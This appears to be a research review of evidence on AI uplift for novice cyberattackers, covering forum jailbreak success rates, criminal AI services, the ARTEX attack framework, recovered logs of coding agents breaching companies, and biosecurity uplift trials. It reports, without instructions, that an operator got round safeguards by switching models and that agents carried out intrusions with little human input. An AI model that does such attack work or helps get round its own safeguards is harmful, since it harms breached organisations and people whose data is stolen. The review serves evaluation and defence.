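Jailbreaks from public forums worked much less often on models from 2024 and 2025. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) gathered 198 prompts from January to May 2025, 43% of them from Discord and 31% from Reddit. They tested 71 variations of each prompt on nine commercial models. Only 2.0% of the attempts succeeded, from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Newer models weren't always more resistant. The success rate fell over time among OpenAI's models but rose among Anthropic's.

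The 2.0% isn't comparable with the 69% from March 2023. Many of the variations were mechanical, and some may have broken prompts that worked as originally posted. Another 44.9% of the responses were ambiguous or only partly compliant, so classifying them differently could change the result a lot. The 2.0% is also a rate per attempt, not per person. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who made fifty would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). But attempts aren't independent, since a prompt that fails once will often fail again, and the developer may close the account before the user has made all fifty. The study tested the prompts at only one point in time, so it cannot show how long any prompt lasted.

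AISI measured how long an expert needed to find jailbreaks that would work across many requests related to biological misuse. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The first took 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

For the argument about novices, the change in method matters more than the hours. The expert broke the first system with something others had already published, which a novice might also have found. For the second system, the expert had to invent a jailbreak, which AISI expects would take a novice far longer. But those 7 hours of work only have to be done once. If the expert published the jailbreak, a novice could use it in minutes until the developer noticed.

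That second system was among the best protected, in one of the best-protected subjects. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some equally recent systems, and that protection was often weaker outside biology. Differences in resistance between systems depended mostly on how much effort developers had put into their defences, and a model's general ability explained hardly any of the variation (R² = 0.097). *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) similarly reports that most of the 28 jailbreaks it studied do not defeat the classifiers now in use for Anthropic's models, though the strongest adversaries can get past them.

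A jailbreak that works on one model may not work on another. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), only 151 of 3,212 prompts (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on all twelve models tested. Reliable jailbreaks carried over least often when the second model had a different *base model*, the version before a developer trains it to follow instructions and refuse requests. Many of the existing jailbreaks may therefore stop working when a developer builds a new model from scratch, even if the developer didn't target any of them.

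### From shared text to paid service

Interest in jailbreaks hasn't declined with their success rates. The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*, jailbreaking was still the biggest topic, and discussion of it grew by roughly three quarters, while discussion of AI as a whole grew by 45%. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49%, which Bitsight's researchers think was partly due to police takedowns and criminals moving to closed channels. Discussion of jailbreaks could fall for the same reasons, so a future decline wouldn't necessarily mean that fewer people use them.

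More talk may also mean that people are having trouble. The security company Sophos describes a "knowledge gap" on such forums, where members ask one another for help with basics such as setup and access. Services that fill this gap can appear quickly. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the person who wrote a jailbreak tutorial posted on 31 March 2026 was marketing a commercial product based on it by 21 June.

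Google Cloud has found underground services that claim to have their own models but rely on jailbroken commercial ones. An update by the commercial model's developer can break such a service, just as it can break a shared prompt, but the seller has a reason to repair it, and the customer doesn't need to know that it broke. How long a novice subscriber keeps access therefore depends more on the seller's skill and persistence than on how long any one jailbreak works.

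The closest thing to a count of users also comes from sales. Earlier in 2026, a breach of one branded criminal chatbot exposed the details of roughly 19,000 users. *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reports on a service with more than 4,000 registered accounts, about 200 of them with a paid subscription. A security analyst told the newspaper that beginners are the main customers for such services. These figures are counts of accounts, so they do not show how many of the customers were novices, what share of all novices they were, or whether anyone achieved more than before.

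In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a collection of more than 100 million posts from the cybercrime underground, covering over 15 years. They found that low-skilled members got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts they already had. They also consider the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors "overstated", because newcomers value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. The paper came out in March 2026, so it cannot reflect most of the period that Bitsight covered, but it is a good reason not to assume that every novice who could obtain a jailbreak would want one.

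### What slows the spread

Secrecy, updates and fraud all slow the spread of jailbreaks, though not equally. In 2023, secrecy delayed the spread of one cluster of prompts by several months. A jailbreak kept within a group benefits only that group's members, but it probably keeps working for longer because developers are less likely to see it. No one knows how common secret jailbreaks are, because those that never leak don't appear in any dataset.

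Updates are the best-supported reason that jailbreaks stop working. They made most of the 2023 jailbreaks nearly useless on the newest version of GPT-3.5, and in AISI's tests the better-protected system required a new attack. Hughes and colleagues likewise found encouraging signs that safeguards are limiting new kinds of harm. Updates also affect novices more than experts, because novices can't look for a replacement as experts can and have to wait until somebody shares one.

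However, updates protect only models that stay on the developer's servers. Nearly every jailbreak for a downloaded open-weight model keeps working for as long as someone keeps the copy, and AISI notes that users can also cheaply remove the trained refusals. Bitsight recorded a sharp rise in mentions of open-weight models, especially among skilled members. AISI estimated in 2025 that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that still holds, blocking jailbreaks on a closed model may delay misuse of a given capability by less than a year, after which users can get the same capability from an open-weight model without a jailbreak from a forum.

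Fraud also slows the spread of these tools, though less obviously. Bitsight's researchers saw forum members discussing a campaign in which about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories spread malware, according to Help Net Security. More than 800 of the repositories posed as add-ons for AI agents. Other products are worthless. The service in Vedomosti's report was advertised as a specialised AI for hackers that could write advanced malware. Researchers found a small, ordinary open-weight model inside it, and the advanced malware was made up. Rapid7, another security company, calls the criminal AI market volatile and says many of its offers are short-lived or deceptive.

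We can't tell from the number of fake tools how many people installed one, or how many gave up looking as a result. Some victims must also be ordinary developers with no interest in crime. But fraud probably hurts novices most, because they are the least able to inspect a program or judge a model's answer. One analyst told Vedomosti that people who pay for an attack tool are unlikely to go to the police if they are cheated.

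## What happened after an open-source attack framework was released?

A scaffold is more likely to keep working than a jailbreak, which can fail when the developer updates the model it was written for, because the scaffold's user can connect it to a different model. The best-documented case of a scaffold spreading among attackers is ARTEX, a free program that probes computer networks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. Its author released it in July 2026, and by mid-November the FBI had warned about it.

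### What the program takes over

ARTEX is a tool for *penetration testing*, in which specialists attack a network with the owner's permission so that the owner can fix the weaknesses they find. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) describes how it works. The operator names a target and an objective in ordinary language. The program splits the objective into tasks for several AI agents, which run existing security tools, read the results and decide what to try next. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects one from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or another developer.

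The framework works much like Ben's program in the broken server example, but it is built for attacks. It plans the attack, chooses the tools and keeps going after failures that would make a person give up. The operator still has to choose the target, pay for a model and judge whether the agents have achieved what they report.

Some attackers were already using AI agents in this way. Anthropic expects attackers to set themselves apart by the scaffolds they build around a model. Its example is an espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025, in which the attackers had an agent coordinate the work. If Anthropic is right, a free scaffold may matter more than a free jailbreak, because anyone can download part of what distinguished the most dangerous attackers.

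ARTEX's authorised purpose does not limit what people can do with it. An operator can tell the agents which systems to leave alone, but CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, noted that the program doesn't technically enforce those limits.

### From release to warning

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published the ARTEX attack framework on GitHub in late July, and at least one attacker seems to have had it within about three weeks. The security company CrowdStrike later investigated break-ins at South Korean financial institutions, in which the attacker took personal data about some 67,000 people. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) reports that the attacker had left prompts, session histories and ARTEX settings where anyone could read them. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found that these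 files had been open since mid-August. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google's analysts have seen several groups, including extortion gangs, use ARTEX since late August.

CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October. The next day Autumn-27 denied any part in the attacks, said the tool was only for authorised testing, and withdrew the ARTEX code from GitHub. The code had been public for about ten weeks.

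Attacks using ARTEX continued after the program was withdrawn on 8 October. In mid-October, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state used it against customers of the American software company ConnectWise. Storm-0940 had been using ARTEX since September, so the withdrawal came too late to affect it. The case of Vapor Panda, an espionage group with links to China, is more telling because the group began using ARTEX after the withdrawal, on 17 October. CrowdStrike had never before seen it use AI tools for its attacks. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in the following 11 days. Vapor Panda may have downloaded the program before it was withdrawn, but copies were still online afterwards.

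On 13 November, the FBI warned that a variety of attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, in sectors including finance, government, energy and healthcare (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). It added that the program was still spreading through copies and a commercial edition.

### How many people have it

The FBI also said that researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the control panels used to run the program, open to the internet in early November. This figure almost certainly comes from the security company Check Point, which found 1,608. Some press accounts credit it to Censys, but Censys found 1,465. Check Point also identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX at some point, including those still running it.

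The number of exposed ARTEX consoles doesn't show how many criminals use the tool. About 650 of the hosts that Censys found were in two blocks of identically configured machines, which leaves roughly 815 that look like separate installations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). Censys found other tools that it classes as threats on 155 of the hosts, but that class includes a scanner by ARTEX's developer, so the overlap doesn't prove bad intent. UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online* reports that Silas Cutler, who did the count, said some installations may belong to authorised testers. However, the scans missed anyone who had set up ARTEX with more care, because it doesn't need an open console to work.

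ARTEX was on more than a thousand machines a little over three months after its public release, even though its author withdrew it during that time. This count of consoles shows how fast a scaffold can spread, but nobody can calculate reach from it because it doesn't show how many of the operators are novices.

### Targets and victims

Several press accounts overstate how many organisations the attackers got into. The largest figure concerns ConnectWise, whose backup service had access to its customers' *tenants*, the separate Microsoft 365 environments where they keep their email and files. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2250 downstream tenants". Microsoft's post, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), says the group attempted to sign in to that many. An FBI statement in Yeni Şafak's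 *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026) likewise refers to "attempted authentication".

The number of tenants that the attackers entered is smaller and less certain. Huntress, a security company that monitors small and medium-sized businesses, confirmed unauthorised access to at least 162 tenants. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports that Huntress later found sign-in attempts from the attackers' address at nearly 1,000 tenants, with more than 300 successes. Microsoft hasn't published a total, and ConnectWise can't see into its customers' tenants. Microsoft cautioned that even a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean that the attackers took data.

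It is also unclear how much ARTEX contributed to this success. Storm-0940 used it to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations, but all of the more than 151,000 sign-in attempts failed. The group got in with a stolen credential that ConnectWise's customers had already authorised, and nobody has explained how the group obtained it. Microsoft attributes the sign-ins that followed to AI agents, but Huntress saw them move through the tenants in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, and took this as a sign of an automated script working from a list. An ordinary script could have done this without AI. The hardest part of the attack may therefore have been stealing the credential, and there is no public evidence that ARTEX was involved in the theft.

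CrowdStrike confirmed that Vapor Panda had gone on to work inside the networks of nine organisations, which is the minimum number of victims. It also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 of the more than 200 targets were compromised. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), that estimate includes cases in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the intrusion succeeded.

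The FBI said that some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining *privileged access*, the kind of control that an administrator has. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) notes that this figure comes from Microsoft's data. It describes the fastest cases. Microsoft also said that most of Storm-0940's attempts had failed, so a typical attempt didn't gain privileged access.

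### Did it help novices?

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that ARTEX enables "threat actors with minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against many targets at once. This claim is the third step of the argument, but it is an assessment by investigators who see attacks after they happen, not a finding from an uplift study.

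Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda, which ran two of the best-documented campaigns, are established groups that have been active since 2021. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that Vapor Panda was already sophisticated and that AI tools let it target hundreds of organisations at once, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. He told CyberScoop that an attacker enters up to 40 commands an hour by hand, but could enter more than 1,500 with ARTEX.

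Vapor Panda's operator also contributed things that a novice could not have downloaded with the program. Recovered transcripts show that the operator stepped in at decision points. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a 2022 file from the organisation's mail server containing keys that apparently still worked. ARTEX evidently made a skilled group faster. If it helps experts as much as novices, both become more dangerous but the gap between them doesn't shrink, which counts against the strong thesis.

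Other users look less accomplished. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker in the South Korean bank case was probably an individual in China seeking money. The attacker left records of the crime on an open server, which a careful professional would be unlikely to do. South Korean police have arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The attackers used mostly ARTEX and stole about 8.2 million records. Rohit Nambiar of Google spoke of a warning shot from unsophisticated "skids", slang for people who run other people's hacking tools with little understanding of them. These are reasons to suspect that some users had little training, but a careless person may still know a lot about hacking, and we can't tell from the arrests what the suspects could have done without ARTEX.

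Check Point's findings offer the closest view of ordinary users. It found ten installations whose owners had misconfigured them, leaving their full databases open. The researchers could read what the operators had asked for and what the agents had done. According to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), operators often set a goal and then did little more than ask about progress or change priorities.

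Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) describes three of these campaigns. In one, from 14 to 29 October, agents attacked ten services that distribute unofficial iPhone apps and stole more than 300 app-signing certificates, three of which were usable. Check Point estimated that the AI models cost between $700 and $1,500, or roughly $230 to $500 per usable certificate. In another, agents spent about five days attacking 13 websites that serve traders in mobile game accounts, and took more than 190,000 sets of login data. About 3.3% of a sample still worked, which suggests around 6,000 live accounts.

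The third campaign aimed to steal cryptocurrency. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 security findings, but the operator earned nothing. The agents sometimes mistook a normal server reply for proof that they had stolen money, an error that a more skilled operator might have caught.

These cases show that an operator has to do little, but not that an operator can know little, since an expert may also prefer to leave the agents alone for a week. The theft of the game accounts still comes close to what the argument predicts, because a person gave the agents a list of websites and a goal and ended up with thousands of working logins. We don't know whether that person could have got them by hand. Check Point's sample probably overrepresents careless operators, because it includes only those who left their databases open.

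### Cairn and CyberStrikeAI

ARTEX is one of several such programs. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) cites a finding by the security company Palo Alto Networks that Chinese-speaking hackers used another open-source framework, Cairn, for 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Google separately found that hackers had used Cairn during an intrusion into the American aerospace sector. Like the ARTEX figures, these don't show how much training the hackers had, but they make it unlikely that ARTEX spread because of something unique to it.

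CyberStrikeAI, which also began as a tool for authorised testing, had been public for longer. Researchers at Team Cymru found 21 internet addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February 2026, according to SC Magazine UK's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks*. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought the project in late September and removed it from GitHub in November because attackers were abusing it. By then GitHub users had made more than 1,300 *forks*, or copies under their own accounts, as The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports. Many people who fork a project never run it, so the number of forks is a poor measure of use. But removing the original had so little effect because there were so many copies, some of which were still available afterwards.

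The security company Kaspersky investigated a mostly human-run attack on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America that also used such a tool. The attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around, did nothing for two weeks, and then installed the CyberStrikeAI agent. The agent started from inside the network and took three to four days to gain control of administrator accounts, compared with three hours in the fastest ARTEX cases.

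Two owners have tried to withdraw a framework of this kind, one after about ten weeks and the other after at least ten months, and both failed. Withdrawal ends the official updates, but other people have maintained their own copies of ARTEX. ThreatBook warned that copies of CyberStrikeAI might not be safe, which may put off some novices.

### The models underneath

A framework like ARTEX needs a model to work, but Check Point's ten installations suggest that model developers can only partly stop its use. Operators had set up American models on three of the installations. Safeguards intervened only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to Chinese models that refused less.

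Stricter safeguards can stop a shared jailbreak from working, but the ARTEX user only had to switch models. The framework remains usable as long as one sufficiently capable model follows its instructions, even if safeguards on other models improve. Better security at the targets may help more, because many of the attacks relied on weak or known passwords and on accounts without multi-factor authentication.

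Attackers usually chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which the FBI attributed to the models' capability, low price and lack of visible safeguards. DeepSeek's recent models are open-weight, so an operator can rent one from a hosting company or run a private copy. Meyers thinks Vapor Panda may have run models on its own machines. Other attackers stole their computing power. CJ Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that the company's decoy systems captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. In one campaign, agents searched for the credentials of paying users of commercial AI models, and the attackers used the stolen credentials to run further searches, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). Amazon couldn't verify the agents' reported successes elsewhere.

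Cheap models also let attackers use far more computation than evaluators usually allow. The theft of the app certificates used about 36 billion tokens, at a cost of 2 to 4 cents per million based on Check Point's estimate. In a single intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read roughly 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the largest budget in AISI's tests on simulated networks, which was 100 million. The comparison is rough because agents may read the same text many times, and the two counts may treat repeated text differently. At the price in the certificate case, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $30 to $60. An evaluator who stops at 100 million tokens to save money may therefore be testing with less computation than an attacker can easily afford.

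In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, so safeguards on a closed model can delay most attackers on these tasks by only about half a year. People using a cheap Flash model were probably further behind. They seem to have accepted this, perhaps because a stronger model adds little against a target with a weak password. The lag should matter more for attacks on well-defended networks.

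The lag also means that a copy of ARTEX can become more useful without anyone improving it. Someone who downloaded the program in September 2026 can connect it to an open-weight model that comes out the following spring. If novices then succeed more often, the better model will be the immediate cause, but they could not have used it as effectively through a chat window. Evaluators who tested novices with a chat window in June 2026 would have missed the framework, which appeared in July. They would need to test novices again with the framework each time a stronger open-weight model came out.

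## How far do AI agents carry an unskilled attacker?

Investigators could seldom tell how much training ARTEX's users had, so its spread is weak evidence about skill transfer. In other 2026 cases, researchers recovered attackers' own prompts, notes and tools, which show more clearly what the attackers could do themselves and what they left to an AI agent.

### An attacker who left the work to the agent

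The most detailed record comes from a server that an intruder was using as a base for attacks on other organisations. The server's owner found out, copied the intruder's files and passed them to security researchers at OALABS. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, describes logs of more than 1,000 sessions with two commercial coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code and occasionally OpenAI's Codex. The logs included the intruder's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning, so the researchers could see what the intruder had contributed and what the agents had done.

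The attacker contributed little. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, he often gave instructions as vague as "recon this". The agent then found which of a company's services were open to the internet, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected the data. Safeguards sometimes worked but often failed. The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

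No evidence confirms that he made any money. The agent wrote reports that put dollar values on the stolen data, but the logs show no sale or ransom payment, though either could have happened elsewhere. He was also bad at hiding his identity. He asked the agent to help edit his CV, which contained his full name and education history, and later confirmed his home internet address to it while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines. On the CSIS ladder, the agent supplied the technical rungs, but he still lacked others that a career criminal needs, such as the ability to stay anonymous.

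The number of breached companies is also a poor measure of the damage. The security company NorForge found more than 20 exposed control panels for Cairn that were probably connected to malicious activity, and Reuters identified some of the targets. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) reports that one of them, the appliance maker SharkNinja, described the affected site as a standalone site with only product support information. Another, the farm equipment company Deere, had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Companies have an interest in playing down such incidents, but some breaches really are minor. The attacker in the OALABS case did take data from his victims, so at least some of his breaches were more serious.

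### Six hundred firewalls

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. It rates the attacker's technical ability as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, so was not a complete beginner. They used at least two commercial AI services to plan the work, write software and produce reports.

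The firewalls' owners had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check at login, so the attacker could get in without exploiting a flaw in the firewalls. Behind some of the firewalls, the attacker then copied complete databases of login credentials and tried to reach backup servers, as criminals often do before they deploy ransomware. There were fewer victims than devices because some organisations owned several.

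The attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. The attacker's notes describe up-to-date software, closed connections and weaknesses that didn't apply to the target. The AI produced technically accurate commands, but when conditions differed from the plan, the attacker could not work out what had gone wrong or think of another approach, and usually moved on to an easier target.

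An attacker loses little by abandoning a hard target when easy ones are plentiful. In *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, security writer Sanabria (2026) describes the criminals who broke into Uber in 2016. They had hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords, and it found more than 100,000 working sets of credentials. They had used only two when the police arrested them. Criminals could therefore find many weak targets long before they had AI agents, but they didn't have enough people to exploit them all.

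This history also qualifies Amazon's judgement that the FortiGate campaign would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. Testing common passwords on thousands of devices needs only a script. AI probably helped more afterwards, when the attacker had to sort through the stolen settings and navigate hundreds of unfamiliar networks.

### What existing skill adds

The FortiGate attacker's failures match what researchers at the network company Cisco found across a wider range of attackers. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 post based on prompt logs and other files that attackers' AI tools left behind, concludes that what operators got from AI depended largely on their existing ability. Unskilled operators could build malicious tools that technically worked, but the tools did little and their makers couldn't improve them. Skilled operators built highly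 effective platforms for breaking into systems, or repeatedly found previously unknown software flaws.

Few of these people were novices at everything. Cisco Talos rated four of them as better at running their operations than at programming. One was an intermediate-to-advanced operator of bulk email systems but only a novice-to-intermediate developer. Another was similarly limited as a programmer but intermediate at running intrusions. He used AI to turn public information about a software flaw into an automated tool for stealing credentials. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that he scanned 9,180 systems and took data from 54. These people planned their operations themselves and used AI to do the programming. The attacker with the vague prompts left even the method to the agent, so his case is better evidence of what AI can do for a real novice.

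The conclusion about skill may also be partly circular, because the researchers judged each operator's skill from the same files that showed what the operator had achieved. Someone whose tools worked badly would look unskilled for that reason, so skill and results would appear linked even if skill made no difference.

Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave each account a risk score based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They then removed technical skill from the score and compared skill with the remaining score. The correlation was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28²). Anthropic's shorter account of the study, *What we learned mapping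 a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), adds that the least skilled users used about 16 different attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

These results conflict with Cisco's less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Guru and colleagues counted techniques, and by that count the unskilled had nearly caught up with the skilled. Cisco's researchers looked at the quality of what people produced. Someone can use 16 techniques and fail at most of them, and Guru and colleagues note that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

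Most of the banned users used AI to prepare attacks. About two-thirds used it to write malware, but only 6.5% used it for *lateral movement*, which means getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network. AI use in the later stages of attacks may be growing, though. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and more low- and medium-skill users asked for help during live operations. Better detection may explain some of the rise.

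Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has since made the bolder claim that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers" and that AI has increased the depth of attacks as well as their speed and scale. In one case, a lone political activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented weakness in the website software WordPress, and it worked against at least four sites. The FortiGate attacker, who couldn't repair a failed attack on a known weakness, was far below this level.

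But the activist may not have been a novice. This person also had a custom scanner and a framework for managing several AI agents, and there is no independent measure of what they could do without AI. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical. The case makes it plausible that AI can help one person get far with difficult attacks, but it is weak evidence that AI does the same for people who start with no skill.

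Skilled attackers have gained as well. In the same set of cases, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. A Chinese-speaking group ran automated research that found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in one month. Two of its members were computing undergraduates, though one had already interned at a security company. Experienced criminals also use Claude Code, the product that the attacker in the OALABS case relied on. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that a suspected ransomware operator used it during intrusions into six organisations in late June 2026.

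### Crossing a threshold without catching up

AI agents can make novices dangerous even if they help experts as much or more. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator considers anyone who can break into ten small businesses in a month a serious threat. Without AI, a novice manages two and an expert 50. With AI agents, the novice manages 14 and the expert 500. The expert's lead has grown from 25 times to about 36 times, but the novice has passed the evaluator's threshold, and the wider gap does not reduce the harm to the novice's victims.

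A threshold based on what a novice can do doesn't depend on how far novices are behind experts. Even if the distinction between the two doesn't disappear, an old estimate of novices' abilities could still be dangerously low.

The choice of target matters much more. If the evaluator's threshold were a break-in at a well-defended bank, the same novice might score zero both with and without AI, even after breaking into many small businesses. The FortiGate campaign suggests that accessing many weakly defended systems doesn't by itself give an attacker the skill to breach stronger ones, since the attacker still didn't know how to deal with a hardened network after hundreds of successful logins.

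How much of an expert's advantage a tool gives a novice must therefore depend on the target. On an unprotected firewall, a common password works as well for a novice as for an expert, so a novice with the right tool may gain nearly all of the expert's advantage. On a network with good defences, the novice may gain almost none of it. A single figure for all cyberattacks would be too low for weak targets and too high for strong ones.

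### Did the know-how come from other people?

These cases support the argument about shared know-how only if the attackers relied on something that other users had worked out and passed on. The OALABS case shows little sign of this. The attacker used a stolen copy of a commercial product and gave it short instructions that anyone could have thought of.

Apart from the coding agent, this comes close to a naive protocol. If evaluators had given novices the same agent at the time and let them type whatever they liked, they might have seen much of what the attacker achieved. A chat-only test would have missed it, but its estimate would have been too low from the start, before know-how had time to spread.

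His success is at least as good evidence that agents have improved. An older agent might have needed a detailed plan from someone who understood hacking, but this one worked out the steps itself, just as newer models do without some of the prompting that users once had to provide. OALABS notes that the models were at least one generation behind the frontier when it published its findings, so a current agent might help a similar person get further.

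The FortiGate attacker relied more on other people's work, including free hacking tools written by specialists. The attack plans also cited academic research on AI agents for hacking. AWS takes this as a sign that the attacker follows such research, but AI wrote the plans and could have added the references itself.

Ready-made agents are a more convincing way for skill to spread, because the user doesn't need the maker's knowledge. Anthropic points out that free frameworks now reproduce much of the scaffolding behind the espionage campaign of November 2025. The security company Symantec found an agent designed to carry out up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), none of the agent's techniques were new, but the researchers think that combining them in one agent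 lowers the skill others need for a broad campaign. They didn't test this with unskilled users.

Incidents can't show how much such packages add, because attackers change models, tools and targets, and investigators see only the combined result.

### Whose records investigators find

Most of this evidence exists because attackers made mistakes. One installed his agents on a server whose owner could copy everything, and the FortiGate attacker left plans and stolen credentials unencrypted on a publicly accessible machine. Cisco Talos also got its collection through errors by the people it studied, and other researchers read databases that ARTEX users had left exposed. Attackers who cover their tracks are mostly missing from the evidence, and they are probably more skilled on average. The recovered records therefore probably exaggerate the share of AI-using attackers who are amateurs and understate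 what the best attackers can do.

The known cases also leave out novices who failed, because an attacker who breaks into nothing leaves no victim to call in an investigator. Perhaps a hundred people as unskilled as the attacker in the OALABS case tried the same thing and only he succeeded, or perhaps most of them did. His logs would look the same either way, so they can't show whether the typical novice gained very little or a great deal. Some novices may also have broken in unnoticed, so the known cases don't necessarily exaggerate how often novices succeed.

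Incident reports sometimes give the share of targets an attacker succeeded against in a single campaign, but hardly ever the share of people who succeeded, which an evaluator of novices needs. The operator who took data from 54 of 9,180 systems succeeded with about 0.6% of them. Even that low rate can cause harm when each attempt takes almost no effort, because 54 organisations or individuals may have lost data. A 0.6% success rate among novices, however, would mean that almost none of them could carry out such an attack.

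Other ways of collecting evidence have different gaps. Anthropic can observe people who use its models even if they secure their own servers. But its study of banned accounts included only those with enough detail to analyse, which probably favoured the busiest users. Symantec detected the attackers' agent with a *honeypot*, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service and recorded whoever tried to use it. This method doesn't depend on attackers exposing their own files, but the decoy didn't run their tools, so the researchers couldn't see how well the agent would have worked against a real victim.

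Nobody observed any of these attackers working on the same targets without AI. The man with the vague prompts might have breached no companies by hand, or he might have breached several with the ready-made scripts that Hughes and colleagues describe.

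## What do controlled trials with novices show?

In the hacking cases, nobody knew what the attackers could have done without AI. Researchers can answer that question in a controlled trial by giving a model to some novices and only the internet to others. Most published trials concern biology. Their participants were novices in the subject or in laboratory work, but some had plenty of practice with AI. None of the trials below compared novices using shared prompts or agents with novices using the same model without them, so the trials measure uplift but provide only indirect evidence about transfer.

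### Answering questions on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and tasks from eight test sets related to biosecurity. Ten novices, mostly from fields such as English and psychology, answered the shorter questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each usually did one long task, either with models or with only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

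After statistical adjustment, novices with models were right just over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those without, so they were about 3.4 times as accurate. In the paper's abstract, they are 4.16 times "more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so the effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

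On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work, models raised the novices' average score from 5.1% to 27.7%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they raised it from 10.4% to 41.3%. Experts who had the internet but no models scored lower than the novices with models on both tests, at 22.2% and 31.0%. This comparison favors the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

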